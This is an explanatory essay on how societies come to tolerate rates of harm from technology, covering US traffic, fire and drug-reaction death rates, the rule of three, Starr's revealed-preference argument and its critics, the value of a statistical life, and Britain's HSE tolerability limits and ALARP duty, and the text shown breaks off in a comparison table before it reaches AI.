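# How societies come to tolerate a rate of harm from technology, and what this means for AI

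## What a residual harm rate is

Motor vehicle crashes killed an estimated 36,640 people in the United States in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. Both figures are projections from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). These deaths occurred even though the country already has seat belts, airbags, speed limits, driving tests and traffic police. Lower speed limits and stricter enforcement would prevent some deaths, but Americans have mostly not adopted them. The same is largely true of other old technologies. Buildings still burn, household wiring still kills people, and medicines that help most patients harm a few.

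Residual harm is the harm that remains after the precautions in use have had their effect. It includes harm that an unused precaution would have prevented, such as the death of someone who would have survived with a seat belt on. According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), about 91 percent of adults in front seats wore a belt that year, but among car and light-truck occupants who died and whose belt use was known, 48 percent were not wearing one.

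A residual harm rate is the residual harm divided by exposure, the amount of use or contact over which the harm is counted. Exposure can be measured in miles, doses, users or years, and the choice of unit strongly affects whether the rate looks small or alarming.

### One death toll, several rates

American traffic causes 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a ten-mile trip has about a 1 in 9 million chance of ending in someone's death, and hardly anyone would stay home to avoid that risk. The person killed may not be the driver. In 2024, 38 percent of the dead were motorcyclists, pedestrians, cyclists or others outside an enclosed vehicle.

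Exposure can also be measured in people and years. The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) estimates that the country had 341.8 million residents in July 2025. Dividing the deaths by that number gives 107 per million residents per year, or about 1 in 9,300.

At the 2025 rate of 107 deaths per million people a year, the risk of dying on the road over a lifetime is about 0.85 percent, or roughly 1 in 120. This uses the 2024 life expectancy at birth of 79.0 years (National Center for Health Statistics, 2026), and it is a rough estimate because it assumes that the 2025 rate holds for a whole life and that age makes no difference. The National Safety Council, a non-profit safety organisation, puts the risk higher, at 1 in 101 on 2024 data, mostly because it counts more deaths. Its *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in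 First Half of 2026* reports 18,460 deaths in that period, down 2 percent on a year earlier, which implies about 18,800 for the first half of 2025. NHTSA's figure for the first half of 2025 is 17,175.

So a 1 in 9 million trip, a 1 in 9,300 year and a 1 in 120 life all describe the same roads.

Comparisons between places also depend on the measure of exposure. Per mile driven, South Carolina's roads were a little under twice as deadly as New York's in 2025 (1.51 deaths per 100 million miles against 0.83). Per resident, they were more than three times as deadly (about 171 deaths per million people against 51). The gap is wider per resident because New Yorkers drive much less. Someone judging how dangerous a drive is needs the rate per mile, while a health official estimating how many residents will die needs the rate per resident.

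Trends over time also depend on the measure. Crashes killed 44,525 Americans in 1975, or 3.35 per 100 million miles driven, and 39,254 in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles. The rate fell by almost two-thirds, but the number of deaths fell by only about an eighth because Americans were driving so much more. This gives officials some choice in which figure to emphasize. NHTSA titled its press release on the 2025 figures *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, although its own table shows fewer deaths in 2014, 2015 and 2019, and a lower rate per mile in 2014.

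### Whose risk, and what kind of harm

Individual risk is the chance per year that a hazard kills or injures one particular person. The figure of 1 in 9,300 averages this chance over all residents, and few people's own risk will match it. In 2024, 30 percent of road deaths happened in crashes where at least one driver was over the alcohol limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre, so a passenger who rides with sober drivers on quiet streets probably has a risk well below the average.

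Societal risk is the chance that a hazard harms many people in one event. Road traffic poses little of it, since the 39,254 deaths of 2024 came from 36,297 separate fatal crashes, barely more than one death each. An imaginary dam above a town of 10,000 people, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of bursting and drowning everyone, would pose about the same individual risk to each resident as traffic poses to the average American. Its expected toll would be one death a year, roughly what traffic would cause in a town of that size. The dam and the traffic would therefore have about the same death rate per million people, even though the dam would kill nobody in nearly every year and the whole town if it burst.

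Harm can also be divided into accidents and misuse. An accident is unintended harm that arises in ordinary use. Misuse is use of a product to cause harm, or in a way its maker warned against. Drunk driving doesn't clearly belong to either category, but official statistics often have to assign each death to one. American death certificates use the codes of the International Classification of Diseases, which has separate entries for accidents, suicides and assaults. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Multiple Cause of Death Public Use File Control Total Table 2023*, which covers every death certificate for US residents that year, lists 3,375 deaths from accidental fires, 183 from suicides by fire and 98 from assaults by fire.

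The line matters most for drugs. *Trends in Drug-Related Mortality in Adults Aged 40–59 in the United States* explains that the classification separates drug poisonings, including overdoses, from adverse reactions to drugs at therapeutic doses. CDC's file for 2023 lists 97,231 deaths from accidental drug poisoning, many of them from illegal drugs, and 320 from adverse reactions. The first figure is more than twice the number of Americans killed by cars, and the second is less than one-hundredth of that number.

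### Four present-day rates

The table compares road deaths with three other kinds of residual harm in the same country, using the same unit. The fire count is from the U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Death and Injury Risk*. The electrocution and drug reaction figures are sums over the relevant codes in the CDC's file, counting only deaths where the code is the underlying cause. The population for that year, 336.8 million, is from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Growth in the U.S. Resident Population*.

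| Cause of death, United States | Year | Deaths | Deaths per million people per year | Count by | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road crashes | 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 107 | NHTSA | Injuries; deaths more than 30 days after the crash |
| Fire | 2023 | 4,371 | 13 | U.S. Fire Administration | Injuries; fires put out in time |
| Adverse drug reactions | 2023 | 320 | 1 | CDC | Reactions that nobody recognised or reported; overdoses |
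| Electrocution | 2023 | 284 | 0.8 | CDC | Shocks that people survived; fires from faulty wiring |

Deaths per million people is a good measure of how much harm a society lives with, but a poor measure of how dangerous a single use is. Nearly everyone in the country is near live wiring all day, while only some people take any given medicine. Death certificates don't show how many people took a drug, so nobody can use them to convert the figure for adverse reactions into a rate per dose.

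The road death figure is the firmest of the four, though NHTSA will still revise it. It covers only deaths on public roads within 30 days of the crash. CDC's 2023 data include another 1,108 deaths from the late effects of earlier motor vehicle accidents, which a 30-day limit excludes. The figure also leaves out the estimated 2.42 million people injured in crashes in 2024, about 62 for every death. Police recorded 6.18 million crashes that year. None of these figures includes near misses, because drivers have nothing to report when they brake in time.

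The number of fire deaths depends on the source. The U.S. Fire Administration's count of 4,371 includes explosions, arson, suicides and cases where fire only contributed to the death. Counting only the deaths that CDC classifies as accidental fire gives 3,375, or 10 per million people. The National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries* gives an estimate of 3,670 for the same year from the National Fire Protection Association, a private body that writes fire codes. The highest count exceeds the lowest by about 1,000 deaths, nearly a quarter of the higher figure. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Statistics* reports 39.9 non-fatal injuries per million people in 2023, about three for each death.

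Electrocutions are easier to count, because an accidental death from electric current is usually hard to mistake for anything else. Some published figures may still be smaller because they cover only certain deaths. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Electrocutions 2011 to 2020*, for example, includes only those that involved a consumer product and happened outside work.

The figure for drug reactions is the least reliable. It agrees with older work, such as *Mortality and years of life lost related to adverse drug events*, which cites a US range equal to 0.8 to 1.2 deaths per million a year. But all such figures depend on what a doctor or coroner writes on the death certificate. Codes for adverse reactions appear about 6,700 times on the 2023 certificates, and only 320 times as the underlying cause. Anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent blood clots, are mentioned 1,879 times and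 listed as the underlying cause of 56 deaths. When a frail patient on one of these drugs bleeds to death, the certifier has to choose between the drug and the illness it was treating, and mostly chooses something other than the drug. Counting every mention as a death from the drug would raise the rate to about 20 per million, which is surely too high, since many of those patients were dying anyway.

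Other records do not establish the true rate. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality trends in deaths attributed to adverse drug reactions with cardiovascular disease*, note that the Food and Drug Administration received nearly 175,000 reports involving a death in 2022. A report requires only a suspicion that a drug was responsible, and patients and doctors leave many reactions unreported, so the count includes some deaths that drugs did not cause and misses others that they did. Guo and colleagues found 321 death certificates for 2020 that named a drug reaction as the underlying cause and also listed heart or circulatory disease, which is already as many as the 2023 file has for patients of every kind. The true rate could plausibly be several times the one in the table.

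### The rule of three

Roads, fires and wiring have caused enough deaths for officials to count, but the evidence on a new product is often only a run of uses in which nothing went wrong. Statisticians have a quick method for that case, called the rule of three. If no failure occurs in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence.

Suppose a company gives a new medicine to 3,000 people and none of them has a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the trial shows only that the rate of serious reactions is below about 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000, not that it is zero.

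If each patient has a chance *p* of a serious reaction, the chance that one patient escapes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and *n* at 3,000, this comes to just under 5 percent, so a medicine that dangerous would show no serious reactions in about one such trial in twenty. A more dangerous medicine would do so less often, and by convention statisticians rule out those higher rates. The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. Lower rates can easily go undetected. A medicine that harms 1 patient in 3,000 has a 37 percent chance of showing no harm in a trial of this size.

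A rate of 1 in 1,000 can mean many injuries once a product is widely used. If a million people then take the medicine, up to about 1,000 serious reactions would be consistent with the trial's results. If those reactions were all deaths within a year, the death rate would be about nine times that of American road traffic. To show from a clean record alone that a product carries less risk of death than traffic does for the average American, researchers would have to follow about 28,000 users for a year with no deaths from the product. One serious reaction among the 3,000 people in the trial would raise the upper limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

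The rule also relies on conditions that real trials only partly meet. Each patient's result has to be independent of the others, so a company learns little about the next batch of pills from 3,000 patients who all took pills from one good batch. The people in the trial have to resemble later users, who may be older, sicker or on other medicines. And the investigators have to notice reactions when they happen, though the death certificates for drug reactions give little reason to assume they will.

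Counting harm in these ways does not explain how a country came to tolerate it. NHTSA compares the 2025 road death rate with the rates of earlier years, not with a level that anyone has declared acceptable. Yet people did choose many of the things that produced these rates, including speed limits, penalties for drunk driving, wiring rules and which medicines to approve. Did anyone making those choices decide that 107 road deaths per million people a year, or 13 from fire, was acceptable? If so, who decided, and on what evidence? If nobody did, some other process led people to tolerate these rates, and it would help to understand that process before asking whether a similar one could settle how often an AI system may fail.

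## Weighing harm against benefit

Societies may settle on a tolerable rate of harm without anyone deciding on it. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that society had arrived at acceptable balances between benefit and accidental death "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". In his account, people take up a dangerous technology, learn what it does to them, and correct it until they can live with the result. Researchers could then use accident records to infer what people find acceptable from what they have put up with, a method called revealed preference. On this view, the rate of 107 road deaths per million people a year is the result of decades of driving and lawmaking, and no official had to choose it.

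### Starr's three claims

Starr wanted a standard for judging large new systems, such as nuclear power stations, and looked for it in statistics on older systems. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, re-examined his method step by step for an International Atomic Energy Agency research project.

Starr began with miners, whose accident rates rose with roughly the third power of their hourly wage. He then estimated the risk of death and the benefit in dollars per person for other activities, and sorted them by whether people took the risk voluntarily, as skiers do, or involuntarily, as people living next to a power station do. When he plotted risk against benefit, the two groups fell along separate curves about a thousandfold apart. He also found that more people travelled by car and commercial plane as the risk fell. By the time nearly everyone travelled by car, the risk of doing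 so had levelled off slightly below the risk of dying from disease.

Starr drew three claims from this. The public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The risk people accept rises with about the third power of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk from a technology that is twice as beneficial. People also judge other risks against the death rate from disease, without being fully aware of it.

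Because Starr's gap between voluntary and involuntary risks is a factor of 1,000, the level of harm a society would accept depends heavily on which activities count as voluntary. Starr put motor vehicles on the involuntary curve, though many drivers choose to drive. Suppose a new technology that nobody can avoid brings the same benefit as cars. Starr's pattern implies that Americans would accept about 36,600 deaths a year from it if road deaths are an involuntary risk, but only about 37 if they are a voluntary one.

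### The same data, fitted again

Otway and Cohen checked whether Starr's data showed the curves he described, starting with the miners. Workers in safe jobs also get paid, so only part of a miner's wage can be compensation for danger. Otway and Cohen estimated the pay for basic services at about $2.00 an hour in 1967 and subtracted it. The rest of the wage rose with risk in a nearly straight line.

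Two hypothetical mines show why the subtraction matters. One pays $2.70 an hour, and the other, which is twice as dangerous, pays $3.40. Total pay is 26 percent higher at the more dangerous mine, and 1.26 cubed is about 2, so the risk seems to rise with the cube of the wage. But subtracting the $2.00 that a safe job would pay leaves $0.70 and $1.40 as pay for the danger, so that pay doubles when the risk doubles.

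Even the straight line may be partly due to chance. Larger coal mines generally paid better than smaller ones, although the smaller ones had more accidents. Otway and Cohen report that other researchers, who added more mining industries and American states to the comparison in 1971, could not justify any general relationship between pay and risk.

The curves for other activities did no better. In the fit to Starr's voluntary activities, accepted risk rose as the 1.8 power of benefit, so doubling the benefit would multiply the accepted risk by about three and a half. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had placed the natural hazards point arbitrarily, because floods and earthquakes bring no benefit. Without it, accepted risk rose as the sixth power of benefit, and doubling the benefit would multiply the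 risk by 64. The two fitted curves also crossed, so there was no fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk. Otway and Cohen thought that control over a risk and the chance to avoid it probably do affect what people accept, but they called any number for the effect speculative.

The benefit figures were just as uncertain. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen showed that the output of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries came to only about $100 per person. They did not claim that either figure was right. But if accepted risk rose with the cube of benefit, a tenfold change in one benefit estimate would change the accepted risk a thousandfold, as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

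Three or four data points are too few to establish or refute a relationship, and Otway and Cohen said that the data did not really justify fitting curves by computer. They concluded that a simple mathematical law was unlikely. Starr had hedged the three claims from the start, and the people who treated them as laws of human behaviour were mostly later writers.

### From what people accepted to what is acceptable

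A perfect fit would still not have told a regulator how dangerous a new technology may be. To get from old accident records to that answer, the argument needs four premises:

1. Long experience brings risk and benefit into balance.
2. People knew the risks and had alternatives.
3. What people accepted is acceptable.
4. The pattern carries over to new technologies.

The supposed balance keeps moving. The death rate per mile on American roads fell by almost two-thirds between 1975 and 2024, so if the 1975 rate was the balance, Americans didn't keep it. A defender of Starr could answer that correction is still under way, and that people ask for more safety as it gets cheaper. That is plausible, but then the accident record for any one year shows only how far the correction had gone. The growth of driving doesn't show that people approved of its risks, either. Otway and Cohen point out that while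 car travel grew about sevenfold, real disposable income grew about fourfold. Many people may have started driving because they could afford a car.

Accident statistics record how dangerous an activity was but, as Otway and Cohen stress, not how dangerous people thought it was. In *Risk Within Reason* (1990), Zeckhauser and Viscusi, two economists who favour weighing risks against costs, describe large and systematic errors in people's judgments of risk. People tend to overestimate rare causes of death such as tornadoes and underestimate common ones such as strokes. They also have great difficulty telling a risk of 1 in 10 million from a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times larger.

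Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford biologist, attacked Starr's paper in the *Washington Post* in January 1970. His main concern was whether people had alternatives. He wrote that he could pay extra for safe wiring at home, look after the appliances and teach his family to be careful, so there was something like a fair market in the ordinary risks of electricity. There was no such market for nuclear safety, and he was "not sure where I could emigrate." Starr replied that people use electricity at home in the same way whether it comes from coal or uranium, so household precautions don't affect the choice between the two. He added that Lederberg's complaint illustrated the difference between voluntary and involuntary risk. Starr was right on both counts, but the exchange also exposes a weakness in his curve for involuntary risks, because when people cannot avoid a risk, the record shows only that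 they did not manage to stop it.

Starr himself rejected the step from "accepted" to "acceptable". He told Lederberg that he had tried to describe the historical balance and had not advocated any standard. Lederberg had understandably read the paper otherwise. Starr had counted about four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts and compared nuclear power with that figure. He assumed that a nuclear catastrophe would cause ten fatal cancers per million people. Lederberg calculated that a nuclear plant could then have a catastrophe every two and a half years and still cause no more deaths than a conventional one. Starr argued that no owner would accept this, because a plant has to run for about 30 years to repay the investment, so owners would demand more safety than the public did. Lederberg answered that the figure of ten was uncertain, since the fallout might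 cause five cancers or 500, and that the calculation left out fetal injury and gene mutation. Starr agreed that counting deaths was only a first step toward a full analysis.

*Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) argues that people accept courses of action, such as driving home, that include risks, rather than accepting the risks by themselves. A driver who would accept the danger of overtaking a slow car to get home sooner would not accept the same danger for no benefit. We can therefore infer very little from an activity's accident rate about what people would accept elsewhere, unless we also consider the activity's benefits and the alternatives to it.

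That matters for new technologies, where the benefits and alternatives will differ again. Otway and Cohen add that technology changes society quickly, so attitudes from one period may not last into the next. Lederberg wanted the sponsors of untried technologies, and those who profit from them, to carry the burden of risk, as the law already required for food additives. Zeckhauser and Viscusi worry about the opposite mistake, arguing that regulators often treat new technologies much more strictly than old ones, and that people end up paying more for products while facing greater risks. Settling such a dispute by experience takes a long time. By the rule of three, investigators would need to observe about 30 million person-years without a death to show that a technology's annual risk of death is below 1 in 10 million.

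### Asking people directly

Researchers can ask people what risks they accept instead of inferring it from accident statistics. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge how risky each of 30 activities and technologies was, how beneficial it was, and how much risk would be acceptable.

Participants generally judged current levels of risk to be unacceptably high, and they saw little systematic relationship between the current risks of the 30 items and their benefits. Both results count against Starr's account. If society had already reached an acceptable balance through correction, people should be fairly content with it and should see larger risks as bringing larger benefits.

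One part of Starr's argument survived. When the researchers used the levels of risk that members called acceptable instead of current levels, they found that people would accept more risk from more useful things. Two basic dimensions, drawn from nine features of each risk, also helped to predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. Fischhoff's later account of this research names unfamiliarity, dread, and the sense that scientists understand a hazard poorly among the features that lead people to demand more safety.

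Seventy-six members of one civic organisation poorly represent the American public, and they did not have to give up anything to say that a risk was too high. A respondent who calls road deaths unacceptable might still vote against a lower speed limit. The survey is good evidence that people can live with a level of harm without approving of it, but much weaker evidence of what they would give up to reduce it.

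### The value of a statistical life

Economists still use revealed preference, but they now look at how much money individuals trade for a small change in their own risk, rather than at the level of risk a whole society accepts. From these trades they estimate the value of a statistical life, the sum a regulator counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. Van Horn and Wilson (1976), in *The Status of Risk-Benefit Analysis*, called the older phrase "the value of human life" misleading and overdramatic. Analysts estimate only how much people will pay to make death a little less likely.

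Wages are one source of such estimates. Suppose 10,000 workers each take a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and each earns $1,170 a year more than for similar but safer work. On average, the extra risk kills one of them each year, and together they receive $11.7 million a year for bearing it. The value of a statistical life is then $11.7 million, though none of the workers has agreed to die for that sum.

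The example uses round numbers to reach the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) figure, which The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* gives as roughly $11.7 million. Somebody chose this figure, unlike the road death rate.

Real estimates are harder because researchers have to separate the effect of danger on wages from everything else that affects them. A researcher who compared the coal mines in Otway and Cohen's data without doing this might conclude that miners accept lower wages to work in more dangerous pits. The method also assumes that workers know the risks and have other jobs to go to, the same assumption that caused problems for Starr.

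People's choices are not consistent either. Zeckhauser and Viscusi describe an experiment that asks people what they would pay to remove one bullet from a six-chamber gun in a forced game of Russian roulette. Removing a bullet cuts the chance of death by one in six whether the gun holds three bullets or one. In theory people should pay at least as much when there are three, since money is worth less to someone who is more likely to die. In experiments they typically offer more to remove the only bullet, because that eliminates the risk. If the price of the same reduction depends on whether it brings the risk to zero, a single value per expected death can only be a rough average.

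A regulator can use the figure to decide when to stop adding precautions. A rule that cost industry $400 million a year and prevented 50 expected deaths would pass, because at $11.7 million each, the deaths avoided are worth $585 million. A second rule that cost another $400 million and prevented only 10 more deaths would fail. The regulator would then be accepting those 10 deaths as part of the residual harm, without ever naming an acceptable death rate.

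The total cost of a harm does not show whether a society should tolerate it. At the EPA's value per life, the road deaths of 2025 cost about $429 billion, but that total is of little use to a regulator without an estimate of what the next precaution would cost and how many people it would save.

Analysts usually discount future benefits, which means counting them for less than present ones. This matters for preventing cancer, because some cancers appear only 20 years after exposure. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, preventing a death 20 years from now counts for about $6.5 million, and at 7 percent, about $3 million. Van Horn and Wilson advised analysts to repeat the calculation with several rates, so that decision makers could see how much the result depended on the rate.

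In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health harm from fine particles and ozone (WGBH, *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, 2026). The change first appeared in a rule that weakened pollution limits for power-plant turbines burning fossil fuels. The agency said its past valuations of avoided deaths and illnesses were too uncertain (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). It said it would keep quantifying emissions until it trusted its models enough to put a dollar value on them again, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, wrote that it would "still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits" (ABC News, 2026).

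Kip Viscusi, who co-wrote *Risk Within Reason*, helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks. More than four decades later, in an email that Newsday quoted, he called the use of a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented". He also said that the air rules in question account for a dominant share of the deaths that recent EPA regulations prevent.

The effect is easiest to see in the imaginary rule that avoids 50 deaths. The rule shows a net benefit of $185 million if the avoided deaths are given a dollar value, and a net cost of $400 million if they are not, even if the report lists them on another page. Leaving lives in their own units is a respectable choice, and Van Horn and Wilson recommended it for cases where an analyst would rather leave the value judgement to whoever makes the decision. But the costs to industry are still in dollars, so the total includes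 them and omits the avoided deaths. Uncertainty is a weak reason for leaving the deaths out, since an uncertain benefit is rarely zero, and the usual remedy is to show the result across a range of values.

### Whose benefit, and whose consent

Analyses that use a value of a statistical life, like Starr's curves, add up harm and benefit across a whole society. A project can pass such an analysis if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if the losers never receive compensation. Fischhoff objects that people living beside a landfill that takes hazardous waste from a large region may be among these uncompensated losers, and that they have no reason to trust that things will even out later.

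Fischhoff proposes instead that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. No level of risk is then acceptable in itself, because nobody can judge a risk without the benefit that comes with it. He compares two people who live by the gate of the same plant. One is a middle-aged worker who chose the cheap housing and short commute, and the other is a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. A fixed limit on individual risk would apply equally to both, whatever their benefits, while Fischhoff's test weighs each person's risks against that person's benefits.

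Judging the trade-off for each person is hard because some benefits are indirect. A pedestrian with no car bears the risk of other people's driving but may also get cheaper food and a faster ambulance because of it, and Fischhoff would count those benefits. The judgment is simplest for medicines, since the patient who risks the side effects is usually the one the drug is meant to help.

In practice, nobody could ask everyone about every technology. Most people have no time to study the risks, and anyone with a veto would have good reason to hold out for more money. Fischhoff therefore proposes something like a jury, in which a small random sample of citizens would get help working through the issues in much more depth than an ordinary survey allows. They would settle general rules about how much benefit should offset how much risk. Scientists would then estimate a technology's effects on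 different people and apply the rules. Fischhoff compares this to the government's power to take land for a road, which requires fair compensation but not the owner's agreement.

The compromise has drawbacks. Because the rules would reflect "reasonable" attitudes to risk, an unusually cautious person would be owed less compensation than they want. An agency would also decide which considerations the citizens may lawfully take into account, and dread might not be one of them. The principle would protect every individual, but officials and a jury of strangers would decide what counts as protection. Fischhoff offered it as a proposal with details still to be worked out, and he did not expect it to replace politics. He thought people care as much about how a decision is made as about what is decided.

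Rayner and Cantor (1987) argue in *How Fair Is Safe Enough?* that disputes about technology are largely disputes about social relations. They reject the common view that experts should first measure a risk and society should then decide what to make of it. They identify three issues in these disputes: how people give their consent, who is liable when something goes wrong, and whether the institutions in charge deserve trust. This would explain why people can accept one plant and oppose another with the same expected death rate. If an operator has hidden its accidents and has no insurance to pay its neighbours, the neighbours have good reason to object even if the risk is tiny.

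The evidence for this view is thin, since Rayner and Cantor tested it only in a pilot study of new nuclear technologies, where conflict was already common. If the view is right, it would also be hard to set a single failure rate, because the rate people tolerate could vary from town to town. They might accept a fairly dangerous technology if the process was fair and reject a very safe one if it was not.

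## Tolerable, negligible and unacceptable risk

Some regulators have nevertheless put numbers on tolerable risk. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the report of a British government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, traces one well-known set to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear stations workers and the public should tolerate. HSE first published them in 1988, and its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to all the hazards it regulates.

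HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when a society is willing to live with it to gain some benefit, and trusts that the risk is worth taking and properly controlled. This does not mean the risk is "acceptable", and some members of the society may still object.

### Three regions

HSE sorts risks into three regions. In the top region a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, and the activity has to change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the bottom region a risk is broadly acceptable, and inspectors do not usually ask for further steps to reduce it. The tolerable region lies between them, and there whoever creates the risk has to assess it properly, keep it as low as is reasonably practicable, and review it from time to time.

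HSE puts the upper boundary at an individual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". The lower boundary is 1 in a million a year for both groups. A worker who spent 40 years at the upper boundary would have about a 4 percent chance of dying from the job.

HSE judged that an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any large group of workers could tolerate for much of a working life, and set the public's limit ten times lower. It said that the upper limits came from the activities that are hardest to control and reflect international agreements. For the lower boundary, it compared the risk with those of everyday life. About 1 in 97 people in the United Kingdom died in 1999 from all causes, so an extra risk of 1 in a million raises the average person's chance of dying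 that year by about one part in 10,000. HSE also pointed out that people already accept risks of this size or larger when they use gas and electricity or fly.

Comparing the limits with the average risk of death makes them look smaller than they are for some people. Girls aged 5 to 14 had a yearly risk of death of 1 in 8,696, so an industrial site that exposed a girl to the public limit of 1 in 10,000 would almost double her risk. Exposure at the lower boundary would raise it by less than 1 percent.

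Like Starr's reasoning, the comparison with everyday life makes a weak inference from what people have accepted to what is acceptable. HSE also asked for opinions. It received more than 150 responses to a draft in 1999 and says most of the comments were favourable. But many of the responses came from organised interests, so they are poor evidence of what people living near a hazardous site would accept.

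### Three criteria and their weaknesses

HSE built its framework from three simpler criteria, which some regulators use on their own.

An equity criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually in the form of a maximum individual risk. HSE objects that regulators who rely on it often have to base decisions on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality, and so overestimate the risk, alarm people needlessly, or spend far too much on small improvements.

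A utility criterion compares the money value of the harm that a precaution prevents with the precaution's cost. It ignores ethical objections and sets no limit on anyone's risk. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one expected death at about £1 million. At that value, a precaution costing £100,000 a year would fail the test even if it removed a worker's 1 in 50 annual chance of dying, because its benefit would be only £20,000 a year.

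A technology criterion requires the best available controls in all circumstances, often without weighing their costs against their benefits. In HSE's example, furniture makers would have to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory.

In the combined framework, the equity criterion sets the upper limit, the utility criterion mainly determines what is required below it, and established good practice applies at every level of risk. The worker with the 1 in 50 risk faces twenty times the limit, so the employer must reduce the danger or stop the work, whatever the result of the cost-benefit calculation.

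Comparing a risk with the upper limit is still only as reliable as the inspector's estimate of that risk, which HSE usually makes for a hypothetical person. At a major hazard this might be a child who never leaves the nearest house. Assuming such a person helps protect real neighbours, but the estimate may be well above the risk that any of them runs.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The duty to keep a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, takes its meaning from an English court case. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and walls of a mine's underground roadway. Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner could leave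 out a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, meaning that the risk was insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

Under HSE's guidance, inspectors applying the test ignore whether a particular firm can afford a precaution, so a struggling company may not run a more dangerous site than a rich one. They count the cost of installing and running the precaution, plus any lost production, minus whatever the firm saves. If several options pass the test, the firm must take the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

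In most workplaces nobody does this calculation. Inspectors compare what a firm does with relevant good practice, such as an approved code, and assume that whoever established the practice had already weighed its costs against the risk. Much of the remaining harm in British workplaces therefore reflects earlier judgements about guards, ventilation and training that did not require anyone to specify a death rate.

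Where good practice gives no answer, a company can calculate what a safety measure is worth. Suppose a chemical company can fit a safety valve that lasts 20 years and cuts the yearly risk of death for each of 1,000 neighbours by 1 in 100,000. It would prevent 1,000 × 1/100,000 × 20 = 0.2 expected deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered sites where major accidents could happen and valued preventing one expected death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that value, the valve's benefit is £330,000, or £16.50 per neighbour per year.

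If the company only had to weigh costs against benefits, it would have to fit any valve costing up to £330,000. The gross disproportion test multiplies that limit by a factor, for which the withdrawn guidance mentions a suggested maximum of 10. At that maximum, the company would have to spend up to £3.3 million, so it could no longer refuse a £1 million valve. These limits leave out discounting. Under HSE's 2001 conventions, which discounted the future at 6 percent a year but raised the value of safety by 4 percent a year, both would be just under a fifth lower.

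The factor rises with the risk people face before the precaution. If the neighbours start near the public limit of 1 in 10,000, it would be close to 10. If they start at about 1 in 90,000, the valve takes them almost to the broadly acceptable level, and the factor would be close to 1. The company would therefore have to spend up to ten times as much in the first case to prevent the same 0.2 deaths. The main justification is fairness to the people in most danger. HSE adds that a larger margin compensates for errors in the estimates, which do more harm where the risk is high. HSE has no formula for the values in between and expects firms to argue each case.

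The courts have not settled how gross the disproportion has to be. In a Supreme Court case that the law firm Burges Salmon identifies as *Quantum v Baker*, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law, which only requires employers to do what is reasonably practicable. People disagree about whether this comment is binding, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*. The taskforce wanted a law that asked whether a precaution was proportionate, but in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers chose to keep "grossly disproportionate" and define it in legislation. The dispute could be worth nearly £3 million to the chemical company.

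### Roads, gas and canoes

The table lists HSE's three limits alongside actual death rates. The British rates come from HSE, and the American road figure is the 2025 death rate per resident, based on NHTSA's estimate.

| Limit or activity | Yearly risk of death | Deaths per million people per year | Chosen or counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Chosen by HSE |
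| US roads, 2025 | 1 in 9,300 | 107 | Counted (estimate) |
| Upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Chosen by HSE |
| British farming, forestry and fishing workers (not at sea), 1999/2000 | 1 in 12,984 | 77 | Counted |
| UK roads, 1999 | 1 in 16,800 | 60 | Counted |
| British construction workers, 1999/2000 | 1 in 21,438 | 47 | Counted |
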